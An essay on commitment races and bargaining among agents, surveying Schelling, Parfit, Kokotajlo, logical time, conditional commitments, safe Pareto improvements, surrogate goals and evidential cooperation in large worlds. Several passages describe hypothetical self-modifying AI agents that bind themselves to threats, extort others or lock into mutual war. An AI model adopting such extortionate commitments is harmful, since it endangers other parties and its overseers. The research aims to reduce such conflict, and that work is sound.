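Schelling argued in his 1956 essay that a bargainer's power over an opponent can depend on his power to bind himself. He imagined a house worth $20,000 to one buyer and no more than $16,000 to anyone else. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can't hope to get one. But the seller could have made a similar bet first, and Schelling warned that if both parties bind themselves, there may be no deal that both can accept.

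Derek Parfit described a more extreme case in 1984. Two people share an island, and neither can hide his intentions. One has a bomb and makes himself a "threat-fulfiller", someone who carries out his threats even when this harms him. He uses the bomb to force the other to work for him. The victim escapes by becoming a "threat-ignorer", since nobody gains by threatening someone who ignores threats. Then the threat-fulfiller forgets that the victim has changed, demands a coconut, and blows them both up when the victim refuses. Parfit thought it was rational for the victim to become a threat-ignorer, but irrational to ignore that particular threat. Each man's disposition helps him only if the other takes account of it before acting.

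Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) set out the general problem in *The Commitment Races problem*. His argument is about consequentialists, by which he means agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent is a bully, because it threatens anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating. It is also a coward, because it gives in to a credible threat whenever resisting would be worse, even if the other side created the danger just to exploit the agent.

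Reputation usually limits this. Even a coward will keep his lunch money if handing it over would attract more bullies. But when the stakes are high enough, or reputation matters too little, an agent that commits early can largely control one that commits later. Each agent therefore wants to commit as soon as possible, while it still knows little about the others or its own options. Two agents may then commit without knowing about each other and find that neither can back down. This could happen even if both only meant to punish unfair demands, since they might disagree about what is fair.

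Kokotajlo worries particularly about artificial agents that can modify themselves. He doesn't claim that disaster is the likely result, and he isn't certain that the problem is a big one. He considers three objections:

- **Intelligent agents would foresee the danger and make better commitments.** Kokotajlo replies that they would all gain by learning more before committing, but that each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to take the larger share of a growing pot or to pass. Both do well if they keep passing, but each wants to take the pot just before the other does. Agents may therefore bind themselves before they are wise enough to do it well.
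- **Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people.** One of his replies is that people can't bind themselves very firmly. A friend of his, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which would have gone badly if she had been able to commit to it. An artificial agent could commit by altering its code, and its threats would be easier to believe. It might also be harder to retaliate against and have less reason to protect its reputation. Besides, people do fight, especially where there is no government.
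- **An agent that fell for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for so many other bad arguments that it would be harmless.** Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it.

The last objection seems weak, because the argument for committing early isn't obviously bad. In the 80–20 game, it is correct for anyone who thinks the other party is less than 60 per cent likely to commit. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) supports the reply about credibility, pointing out that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand decisions to machines. It also notes that the ability to make credible commitments can serve both promises and extortion. For example, ransomware works better if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment.

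### What "first" means without a clock

Schelling's buyer has to make his bet before the seller makes one. Kokotajlo points out that in a commitment race, "first" doesn't refer to clock time. If B lives a million years before A but can work out that A will commit to 80, B has to treat that commitment as settled.

Logical time is the order in which agents work out facts about each other. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski 2018) introduces the idea with a chess player who thinks about moving his bishop. He imagines the rest of the game, sees that he would lose, and makes a different move. His real move depends on the imagined game, so the imagined game is earlier in logical time, even though it never took place. Similarly, someone who predicts another's choice and responds to it is logically later than that choice. Being later is often an advantage, because the later agent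 knows more, but in Chicken it is better to be earlier, so that the other driver predicts you and swerves.

Demski presents logical time as an informal aid to intuition. He imagines a machine that proves every theorem in some order, such as from the shortest proof to the longest, and dates each fact by when its proof appears. But a machine with stronger axioms may have a shorter proof of the same fact, so two agents who reason in different systems may disagree about which of them is earlier. Nash equilibrium avoids the question of who is earlier by letting each player respond to the other's choice, which would put each of them later than the other.

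An agent can therefore do worse by thinking about the other side. Suppose A can tell whether B will try to predict him. If B will, and would give way if he found that A had committed, A commits and B gets 20. If B will decide without looking, A can't influence him, and they play the original game, where each expects 32 in the symmetric equilibrium. Predicting A's choice lowers B's expected payoff by 12, even though the information is free and accurate, because A foresees how B will use it.

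This is awkward for parties who can't communicate, since nearly everything that might help them settle on terms requires thinking about each other. B has to ask what A would expect in order to look for a focal point, and what A would do in order to estimate A's disagreement point. Either question could lead B to discover that A has committed to 80.

The title of Demski's post refers to the more hopeful idea that an agent can study simpler versions of its game, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. These versions are in its logical past, much like earlier rounds of a repeated game. Two agents who both reason this way could cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, with each doing what the other did in the previous "round". But repeated games have so many equilibria that almost any outcome can persist, including 80–20. In repeated Chicken, a player who always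 drives on can also teach the other to swerve, so the players may compete over who teaches whom.

### Why becoming updateless is risky

Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making "a bunch of commitments all at once". He thinks consequentialist agents have strong reasons to do it as early as possible.

An agent chooses its commitment based on what it believes at the time. Suppose it expects 30 per cent of other parties to commit to 80. Committing then yields 56 units on average and holding back yields 41, so it commits. It could plan to hold back if it ever learned that most others commit. But others who foresaw this plan would have a reason to commit, so the agent may prefer to ignore whatever it learns about them. If it commits and 90 per cent of the others do too, it averages 8 units, when holding back would have averaged 23.

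Updatelessness can also make an agent yield. One that starts out expecting 70 per cent of others to commit does better by not committing, and may go on giving way to everyone. When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He has since been glad that he couldn't commit to it.

### Commitments that depend on the other's

One remedy is for each party to commit to 80 unless he notices that the other has committed. Suppose each notices the other's commitment with probability *q*, independently. If both notice, both hold back and get 50 each. If only one notices, he gets 20 and the other gets 80. If neither notices, both get nothing. On average each gets 100*q* − 50*q*², which is 49.5 when *q* is 0.9 and more than 32 whenever *q* is above 0.4.

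But whenever *q* is above 0.4, each party also gains by dropping the condition. If *q* is 0.9 and only B keeps the condition, A gets 80 nine times in ten, for an average of 72. When the parties can see each other better, this commitment helps them both more, but exploiting it also becomes more tempting.

A stronger condition would reward only parties who accept the same condition. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) traces this idea from Ludovic Renou's 2009 work on unconditional commitments, in which a player rules out some actions in advance. No such commitment produces mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In 2010, Kalai and colleagues let each player's commitment depend on the other's. If each player commits to cooperating on condition that the other does too, neither has a reason to change.

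The simplest version is a computer program that *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) credits to McAfee. It cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. A and B could each submit a program that holds back against a copy of itself and commits to 80 against anything else. If B submitted any other program, he could get no more than 20, so the equal split is an equilibrium.

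These programs still don't determine the terms. With a shared random signal, A and B could write a matching pair that gives A 70 on average and B 30, and that would also be an equilibrium. If two programs both aimed at an equal split but differed by one character, each would commit to 80 and both parties would get nothing. The 2024 paper observes that earlier work on such programs concentrated on their equilibria and didn't study how players might fail to coordinate on one. According to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, requiring agents to reveal strategies or source code may also be impractical, and agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways.

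Making a commitment conditional does not remove the time pressure either. A party has to decide which exceptions to allow, and choosing them well takes a lot of thought about the kinds of agent he might meet. While working this out, he may discover a kind that will demand 80 whatever he does, and making an exception for it would mean giving way.

### Adding a delay

A protocol called Boomerang tries to give parties time to correct a collision. They make their commitments through a shared system, such as the Ethereum network or an international body, which records when each one arrives. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and until then the party who made it can decide whether to withdraw it. He submits this decision in sealed form and reveals it after the delay. Only the party who committed later can make his decision depend on the other party's. The decisions are sealed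 because if a party could prove early that he wouldn't withdraw, there would be a new race to do so.

Suppose A commits to 80 one second before B does. During the delay they see the clash. A keeps his commitment, and B decides to withdraw his unless A withdraws, so A gets 80 and B gets 20. If each was equally likely to commit first, each could expect 50 beforehand, because no units are lost in collisions.

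A further rule lets the earlier party make a decision conditional on a later offer, so the two can replace a hasty result with a better one. In one example, Alice would gain 10 by driving on, while Bob would swerve into a shrubbery and lose 20. Bob instead offers to stop if she does, declare her the braver driver and pay her one unit, which gives Alice 11 and Bob −1.

The protocol leaves one race at the very beginning, where speed still decides who gets 80. B might also refuse to withdraw to build a reputation for ruthlessness. The hardest part may be persuading everyone to use the shared system, because a party who can bind himself more easily elsewhere avoids the delay. The protocol isn't available for an acausal trade, because the parties have no common registry and no neutral record of logical time.

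### Disclosing information on conditions

Some incompatible demands come from ignorance about the other side's strength. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, consider two countries in a dispute over territory. The first offers a split, and they fight if the second rejects it. Only the second knows whether its army is strong. If the first thinks that army is probably weak, it may offer too little, and the second will fight if its army is strong. Letting inspectors in could prevent this, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack, so the second country keeps them out.

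DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a device that commits each player to an action and a rule about disclosure. The second country would reveal its strength only if the first had submitted a device that committed it to the agreed settlement. If a player submits any other device, the others tell that player nothing and take whatever action most limits its payoff. This improves on devices that disclose unconditionally, which leave the player who reveals information open to exploitation. DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe a version made of computer programs that don't have to be exact copies of each other. In this version, no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating.

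They prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives every player at least what it could expect while the others were punishing it. In the 80–20 game, a party can still get 20 by holding back when its opponent punishes it. The theorem therefore allows every split from 80–20 to 20–80, as well as wasteful outcomes such as 30 each. The players must submit their devices independently, so they still have to choose the same outcome before the devices can help. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe the result as an upper limit on cooperation between agents that can read each other and commit credibly, which they say current systems can't do.

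### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposes that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) should refuse to model the other side until it has made its own commitment. On this view, the agent is under little time pressure. It has to commit before it examines the other's commitment, and before it has used so much computing power that others can no longer work out what it has committed to. Until then, it can take as long as it likes to decide what demand would be reasonable. Nobody can gain by threatening it, because by the time it learns of the threat it can no longer give in.

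This works only if the agent can think carefully about its own demand without accidentally imagining the other side in enough detail to be influenced by it. The author soon became less sure of this and on 13 April gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working. Three days later the author reported a possibly fatal flaw in the argument.

The flaw concerns a "rock with an ultimatum", an agent so simple that nobody can bargain with it. Suppose that A has resolved never to accept 20. A could make one exception and give way to any party that bound itself to 80 without foreseeing the exception. Against such a party, A would get 20 instead of nothing. The exception can't have encouraged that party, since it applies only to those who didn't foresee it. A therefore seems to have every reason to add it. But if everyone adds it, agents that bind themselves to 80 without thinking about the others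 get what they demand, which restarts the commitment race.

A reader replied that refusing to give way to a rock punishes the earlier decision to become one, even if the rock itself can't respond. If giving way to rocks became common, agents would disguise their plans as thoughtlessness, and others would learn to refuse anything that looked like a rock. The author thought this might be a better account than the original. But it requires A's refusal to influence minds that may be much simpler than A's and unable to simulate A. The author suggested this might happen if A's reasoning is built from simpler parts that those minds can imagine.

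### Making a collision less costly

The author still thinks that another part of the proposal could stop a small clash from becoming a disaster. Suppose each side commits to demanding 51 per cent of a pie. Each then destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus half a percentage point for each point its own share falls short of 51. They end up with 47 per cent each, instead of nothing. The extra punishment is meant to deter a party from claiming 70 per cent on the small chance that the other asks for only 30.

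Under this rule, if both sides demand *D* per cent, each is left with 200 − 3*D*. Demands of 55 leave them with 35 each, and demands of 60 leave them with 20. Above about 67, both get nothing, so the rule would not help two parties who had both committed to 80.

Reducing the penalty when both parties commit can also make this outcome more common. If each party in the 80–20 game got 10 when both committed, and each still committed 60 per cent of the time, each would expect 35.6 instead of 32. But committing would now be worthwhile whenever the other's chance of committing was below 75 per cent. In the new symmetric equilibrium, each commits 75 per cent of the time and expects only 27.5, which is less than the 32 each expected under the harsher penalty.

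Safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022, are meant to avoid this. They are changes that make every party better off however the parties would have played the original game. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) looks for joint commitments that replace a game with one that has the same strategic structure but a better outcome in every case. Suppose A and B each had to spend 10 units on weapons whatever they chose. If they agreed to play for the same stakes with harmless tokens instead, each would be 10 units better off in every outcome. Their reasons for committing or holding back would stay the same, and they wouldn't need to agree about how likely either was to commit.

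The original 80–20 game can't be improved in this way. Three of its four outcomes already use all 100 units, so nobody can raise the payoff from a collision without changing the incentives. The 2026 paper's agreements are also joint and binding, but parties who can't communicate would each have to adopt them alone.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, argues that safe Pareto improvements can reduce the harm from conflict between AI systems without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement on what is fair. But he warns that AIs or the people overseeing them could lock in commitments that rule these improvements out, or weaken other parties' reasons to accept them.

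## Two ideas of a fair share: when bargaining solutions clash

Suppose A and B face the 100-unit problem and each wants only his fair share. A thinks the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is fair, so he claims 66.7. B prefers the Nash solution and claims 50. Their claims add up to 116.7, so both get nothing. If each had followed the other's rule, A would have claimed 50 and B 33.3, and 16.7 units would have gone unclaimed. A's payoff comes first:

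| | B claims 50 (Nash) | B claims 33.3 (Kalai–Smorodinsky) |
|---|---|---|
| **A claims 50 (Nash)** | 50, 50 | 50, 33.3 |
| **A claims 66.7 (Kalai–Smorodinsky)** | 0, 0 | 66.7, 33.3 |

A gains 16.7 by using his own rule if B uses it too, and loses 50 if B doesn't. He should use it only if he thinks there is more than a three-in-four chance that B will. B should use the Nash solution only if the chance that A will use it too seems greater than two in three. Unless they are fairly confident of this, both do better to follow the rule that favours the other. A can also safely claim 50, because B has no use for more than that, while B has no safe claim because A could ask for all 100.

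But people who think their rule is right may see a larger claim as an attempt to exploit them. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that modify themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash solution gives, and the other to demand more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war. In the 100-unit problem, B would punish A for claiming 66.7 instead of 50, and A would punish B for claiming 50 instead of 33.3. If each lost 40 units from the punishment, both would end up at −40, which is worse than accepting either rule.

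### Agents trained on different norms

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested what happens when artificial agents learn different standards of fairness and then meet. They distinguish three kinds of game, in which players get nothing unless they choose the same option:

| Game | Both choose the first option | Both choose the second option |
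|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Symmetric bargaining | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Asymmetric bargaining | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In pure coordination, the players don't care which option they match on. In symmetric bargaining they do, but they can settle the matter by tossing a coin that both can see. In asymmetric bargaining, reasonable rules give different answers. When the options are (4, 1) and (2, 2), the first has the highest total payoff and the second has the highest minimum payoff. Tossing a coin between them maximizes the Nash product, with average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the same coin toss, since it gives each player three-quarters of their best payoff.

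A welfare function is a rule for scoring outcomes by how good they are for everyone. Requiring it to be impartial between the players rules out some claims. If the two options gave payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial function would favour the second, which has a lower total, is less equal and is worse for whoever gets least. But impartial people can still disagree about the asymmetric game above.

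The experiments used four repeated games. Two of them, the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player collect coins on a grid, and each loses points when the other takes a coin of his colour. The other two are the asymmetric bargaining game above and an asymmetric version of the Coin Game, where the players can collect some coins only by stepping on them together. Collecting only these joint coins gives the highest total, but one player benefits more. Under a norm based on equality as well as the total, the other player can sometimes take a coin of his own colour without retaliation.

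Stastny and colleagues trained some agents with LOLA, a method in which each agent accounts for how its own changes will affect what its partner learns. Others used a form of tit-for-tat. These agents learned one strategy that maximised a chosen welfare function and another that minimised the partner's reward, and they switched to the second when the partner seemed to defect. The welfare function was either the total reward or the total minus a penalty for inequality. The researchers then paired agents that had trained separately.

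Where there was one obvious way to cooperate, these pairs usually did. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse if they had the same welfare function, and much worse if they had different ones. The table gives scores for the tit-for-tat agents in the asymmetric Coin Game. A score of 0 means cooperation failed completely, and 1 means the outcome was the best possible by at least one of the two welfare functions.

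| | Player 2 maximises the total | Player 2 values equality | Player 2 accepts either norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 maximises the total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Player 1 values equality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Player 1 accepts either norm** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with different norms scored either 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player had which norm. Judging by the 100-unit problem, each player in the pairing that scored 0.12 probably had the norm that favoured himself, so their claims clashed. In the pairing that scored 0.92, each probably had the norm that favoured his partner. Some agents also mistook their partner's attempts to follow an impartial norm for defection and punished them, as in Kokotajlo's story.

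Stastny and colleagues use the term "norm-adaptive" for the agents that accept either norm. Such an agent first checks whether its partner is following another norm on its list. If so, it picks again from the list at random. It punishes only behaviour it classes as defection. With at least one adaptive player, scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.95. In the repeated bargaining game, coordination failed only when the players' lists had no norm in common.

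Adaptive agents are easy to exploit, however, because one that accepts both norms ends up following whichever its partner insists on. If A accepts both solutions to the 100-unit problem and B accepts only Nash's, A always gets 50. Each player therefore has a reason to accept fewer norms. These agents also know each other's rewards and watch each other over many rounds, whereas parties who can't communicate have only one attempt and no behaviour to observe.

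The 2026 tests of language models by Aharon and colleagues were more about matching answers than dividing gains, but they too suggest that agents can coordinate well within their own group and still fail with outsiders.

### Refusing some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a compromise between accepting every unfair claim and refusing them all. Someone who faces an unfair claim should accept it just often enough that the claimant gets, on average, slightly less than his fair share.

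Suppose B thinks 50 each is fair and A claims 66.7. If B accepts with probability *p*, A expects 66.7*p*, which is less than 50 if *p* is below 75 per cent. At 74 per cent, A expects 49.3, which is 17.3 less than he claimed and 0.7 less than he would have got by claiming 50. B expects 24.7, which is 8.7 less than B would get by always accepting.

| A's claim | B accepts just under | A expects just under | B expects about |
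|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 91% | 50 | 41 |
| 66.7 | 75% | 50 | 25 |
| 80 | 62.5% | 50 | 12.5 |
| 95 | 53% | 50 | 2.6 |

The parties therefore lose much less from small disagreements than in the demand game, where both get nothing if their demands exceed the total by any amount. But if A sincerely believes in the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, he will treat B's claims the same way. When B proposes 50 each, A thinks B deserves only 33.3, so he accepts just under two-thirds of the time and both expect about 33.3. If each is equally likely to make the proposal, A averages 41.7 and B 29.2. Each would do better by adopting the other's rule, since A would get 50 under B's rule and B would get 33.3 under A's. Graded refusal thus reduces the damage from an honest disagreement and stops either party from gaining by pretending to believe in a more favourable rule.

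When neither can see the other's claim, B has to predict A's. He accepts a claim of 66.7 by claiming 33.3 and refuses it by claiming 50. If A claims only 50, he gets it whatever B does, though B loses 16.7 units if he gives way unnecessarily. If A claims 66.7 and B doesn't foresee it, B claims 50 and they both get nothing. So if B predicts correctly nine times in ten, he can give way up to 83 per cent of the time when he foresees the larger claim, and A will still expect no more than 50 from making it.

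The rule also requires A to predict B's policy, since a policy that A doesn't know about can't deter him. But A must not be able to predict B's random draws, or he would claim 66.7 exactly when B was about to give way.

### Why a good decision theory isn't enough

In the discussion of DiGiovanni's research agenda, a reader said that smart agents with a good decision theory would solve this problem by refusing unfair demands in a graded way. Nobody gains by making an unfair demand of an agent known to refuse in this way. The reader had in mind logical decision theories, under which an agent chooses as if deciding for everything that depends on the same reasoning, including accurate predictions of its choice.

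DiGiovanni replied that the other side may have committed before knowing this. He had argued in 2023 that a strategy can be the best choice in advance and still turn out badly. Every war leaves both sides worse off than some deal they could have made, but each may have had good reason to risk war.

Graded refusal deters A only if he is nearly certain that B will use it. Suppose B will either always accept a claim of 66.7 or accept it 74 per cent of the time. By claiming 66.7 instead of 50, A gains 16.7 units if B always accepts, and loses an average of only 0.7 if B sometimes refuses. The larger claim is worth making if the chance that B always accepts is more than about 4 per cent. If B's graded refusal meant accepting only half the time, that chance would have to be more than 50 per cent, but B would average only 16.7 whenever A still claimed 66.7.

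Updatelessness doesn't remove this uncertainty, because two updateless agents who ignore each other's demands are still playing Chicken without seeing each other's move. Logical decision theory helps if A's choice of a fair claim strongly implies that B will also choose a fair claim, but agents with different origins and values have little reason to expect that.

The conditional commitments that work in the prisoner's dilemma don't solve the problem either, because A and B disagree about which deal counts as cooperating. DiGiovanni still expected smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more kinds of agent will accept a symmetric demand than a lopsided one. He objected to treating their decision theory as grounds for confidence that they would avoid it.

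Yudkowsky has also suggested that each side prepare a series of concessions. Each step leaves the side making it worse off and the other side slightly worse off too, so neither profits by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness. In the 100-unit problem, B would start at (50, 50) and reduce his own share, while A would do the same from (66.7, 33.3). They would meet just below (50, 33.3), about what they get by following each other's rule. But if B expects A to give in without a fight, he may refuse to take part, especially if he thinks a safe way out of conflict would encourage A to claim more.

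### Keeping the claims but not the war

The safe Pareto improvements mentioned in the previous section make a clash less harmful but don't resolve the dispute about fairness. If fighting would leave A and B at −40 each, they could bargain as if a clash would still have that result, but not actually fight. Each would then end up with 0 instead of −40 after a clash, whoever was right about fairness, but the 100 units would still be lost.

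*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, gives the example of two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory. The parties instruct their delegates to hold a lottery instead, in which each party's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Single combat between champions is an imperfect historical precedent.

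The idea grew out of surrogate goals. Caspar Oesterheld proposed these in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems. An agent with a surrogate goal cares about something it has no other reason to mind, such as being shot with a water gun. It gives in to threats against this goal as readily as to equally credible threats of real harm. If threats against the surrogate goal are slightly easier to carry out, someone who wants concessions will make those instead. The agent concedes as often as before, but threats that are carried out no longer damage anything it originally cared about.

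Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2022 theory is for principals who let delegates play games on their behalf but can't assign probabilities to how the delegates will play. It uses what *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) calls outcome correspondences, which are assumptions that if the delegates would reach a certain outcome in one game, they would reach a corresponding outcome in another. One such assumption is that delegates play games with the same structure in the same way. If that is right, the principals can replace a dangerous game with a safer one that has the same structure, without knowing who would win either game. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the method to other assumptions of this kind.

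DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé consider players who assign probabilities to what the others will do, and who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. In their example, two people let AI assistants arrange a meeting. Meeting in the first slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second. The second slot reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, there is no meeting and both people get nothing. Each person thinks the other's program will probably give way to one that always insists on its user's preferred slot, so both submit programs that insist, and they miss the meeting.

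A renegotiation program avoids this by first working out what would happen if both sides followed their original programs. If the result is wasteful, it proposes an outcome that is better for at least one side and worse for neither. If the other program proposes the same improvement, both carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their original programs. In the example, two such programs could replace every missed meeting with the third slot.

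The 2024 paper proves that each player does at least as well by using some renegotiation program, provided they are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. If the players' proposals differ, they get what they would have got without renegotiating.

### Agreeing on the improvement

A and B may also disagree about which improvement to make. If A proposes replacing a clash with (66.7, 33.3) and B proposes replacing it with (50, 50), their proposals clash too. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem.

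The 2024 paper offers a partial solution. Each program submits a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program, and a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from those that both accept. Each player can safely add to his set any outcome that gives the other player no more than that player's least favourite efficient deal would, because this doesn't reward the other player for refusing a better deal. If both players add all such outcomes, each is guaranteed at least his payoff from his own least favourite efficient deal, which is 1 in the scheduling example.

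In the 100-unit problem, the efficient deals run from (50, 50) to (100, 0), so the guarantee is 50 for A and nothing for B. If B had no limit, the efficient deals would include (0, 100), and the guarantee would be nothing for either of them. The guarantee is therefore most useful when a clash is worse than giving in completely. If A and B would otherwise fight and lose 40 units each, the guarantee raises A's payoff by 90 and B's by 40.

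The proof assumes that players are certain others won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate. They must also be certain that if they add outcomes of this kind, the other side will change its own set only by adding some of the same outcomes. If both sides accept additional outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the selection rule's original choice, the rule must not then choose an outcome that is worse for anyone than that original choice. Players also have to submit their programs independently and be able to read each other's code accurately. Even then, the paper shows that they may do no better than the guarantee.

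### When a softer clash leads to larger claims

The main objection is that people may claim more if they lose less from a clash, as they do in the 80–20 game when the penalty is smaller. With a guaranteed 50, A has nothing to lose by claiming 66.7, or even 100.

DiGiovanni acknowledges in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that the 2024 algorithm has a flaw of this kind because it makes its fallback offer unconditionally. He thinks it would be easy to limit the offer to parties who haven't raised their demands in response, but says this still needs checking.

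He considers two versions of that condition. Participation independence requires A to claim what he would have claimed if B had refused to take part. Foreknowledge independence requires A to claim what he would have claimed if he had known in advance that B would refuse. Suppose A claims 60 because he expects B to take part. If he would still claim 60 after B refused, but would have claimed only 50 had he known in advance that B would refuse, he meets the first condition but not the second. If B then refuses, the proposal has made a real war more likely. Researchers haven't settled which condition people should insist on.

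Oesterheld has also pointed out that showing a mock war is better than a real one doesn't show that it is the best alternative. A and B might each do better still by giving their delegates some third set of instructions. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé try to solve this problem by letting players apply renegotiation to any program they might have chosen, instead of to one fixed default.

Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments, because an agent that no longer expects real harm could commit to riskier demands. A precaution taken for other reasons could also block surrogate goals. In DiGiovanni's example, developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, but a war between AIs then kills everyone, so nobody can approve a surrogate goal. He plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that rule out safe Pareto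 improvements. So far he reports only an informal finding that they mostly reason poorly about the subject, even with a lot of background material.

These proposals also require each party to know what the other would have done in different circumstances. B needs to know that A would have claimed 66.7 even if a clash had meant war. B might learn this by reading A's code, or might only need to check that A has adopted a surrogate goal and handed the bargaining to an agent with that goal. Parties who can't observe each other would have to infer what the other would have done, and they would also need to simulate the same war and get the same result.

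## A compromise across a multiverse: many and infinitely many parties

Most of the bargains so far have had two parties. In 2017 Oesterheld proposed a compromise among agents throughout the universe or multiverse, which he thinks is probably so large that it contains many civilisations that can never affect each other. Some of their inhabitants presumably reason much as we do, so an agent's choice to cooperate is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will cooperate too. He argues that all these agents should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, with impartial weights that give everyone the same gain from the compromise. Researchers now call this evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

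### Why slight similarity could be enough

The argument starts from a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people who can't communicate each answer C or D. Answering C gives each of the other 19 people $2, while answering D gives the player $5. If everyone answers C, they get $38 each, and if everyone answers D, $5 each. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by answering D.

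But Hofstadter has told the players that he chose them because they think alike. If answering C makes each of the others more likely to answer C, it brings a player an expected $38 times that increase in probability, so he should answer C if the increase is more than about 13 percentage points. With 1,000 players, an increase of a quarter of a percentage point is enough. In a very large universe, then, agents could have reason to cooperate even if they are only slightly similar.

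In Oesterheld's version, an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives where there is hardly any left. She can reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 to her, or build a society full of art, science and happy lives, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere. One of those agents has plenty of art and could easily relieve a lot of suffering. If the two reason alike, both do better by advancing each other's goals.

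An agent can gain from cooperation even if the agent it helps can't help it back. Suppose three agents stand in a circle, and each can keep 1 unit or give 3 to the next. If all of them give, each gets 3 instead of 1, although no two of them help each other. If they reason similarly, an agent that refuses to give because the recipient can't give anything back should expect the agent behind it to refuse too. Oesterheld therefore thinks agents should help similar reasoners who can't return the favour.

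### Types and beliefs

The agents still have to choose the weights. Normalising everyone's utilities can leave some agents worse off, so Treutlein treats the choice as a bargaining problem. In his model (2018, revised 2023), each player is a separate universe containing one civilisation. A player's type consists of its values and its options. All players start with the same prior probabilities over types, and each then learns its own type and updates.

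He assumes that utilities are additive, meaning that payoffs are sums of what each player contributes. This excludes anyone who cares about average happiness across the multiverse, or who values a good less the more of it exists elsewhere.

Suppose all *n* players switch from their selfish actions to a compromise. Let Δ<sub>*s*,*t*</sub> be the resulting change in what each player of type *s* contributes to each player of type *t*, and let *p*(*s* | *t*) be the probability that a player of type *t* gives to any other player being of type *s*. A player of type *t* gains if

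Δ<sub>*t*,*t*</sub> + (*n* − 1) Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *p*(*s* | *t*) Δ<sub>*s*,*t*</sub> > 0.

The first term is the player's loss in its own universe. The sum covers all the other universes, including the losses in those where other players of its type also compromise.

One of Treutlein's examples has two equally likely types of player. A selfish action gives 3 to every player of one's own type and nothing to the other type, while a cooperative action gives 2 to everyone. If everyone switches from the selfish action to the cooperative one, each player gets 1 less from their own action but an average of 0.5 more from each other player's. With two players, each expects 4 if both cooperate and 4.5 if both are selfish. With three players the expected payoffs are equal, and with ten each expects 20 from cooperation and 16.5 from selfishness.

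With very many players, the loss at home hardly matters. A player then gains if it thinks more than a third of the others belong to the other type. If it expects fewer, it loses under these terms, and only a smaller trade could help it.

Some of the other agents may not reason this way. Treutlein finds that this matters only if it changes the balance between types. If one in a hundred agents of each type cooperates, a player in a large enough universe still gains. But a player loses on these terms if its own type is more than twice as likely to cooperate as the other type.

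Players who agree on an outcome may still not know what each should do to reach it. Suppose each of two players can produce any pair of payoffs that adds up to 1, and both get 0 if there is no deal. The Nash solution is (1, 1), but they can reach it in many ways. If player 1 contributes (2, −1) under one plan and player 2 contributes (0.5, 0.5) under another, they get (2.5, −0.5), which is worse for player 2 than no deal. When the frontier is curved everywhere, only one contribution from each player fits the solution. Treutlein expects this coordination problem to be rare.

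### Who counts as one party?

With many parties, some will have the same goals. Treutlein considers three players, of whom players 1 and 2 have the same utility function. Without a deal, players 1 and 2 each get 2 and player 3 gets 1. Cooperating produces one more unit, which they can divide between the shared goal and player 3's goal.

Every player's best possible gain is 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives all three the same gain. The shared goal gets half the unit, and the payoffs are (2.5, 2.5, 1.5). If the shared goal gets *g*, the Nash solution maximises *g* × *g* × (1 − *g*), which is largest when *g* is two-thirds. The payoffs are then about (2.67, 2.67, 1.33). (Treutlein prints 2.3 for player 3, but a surplus of 1 allows only 1.33.)

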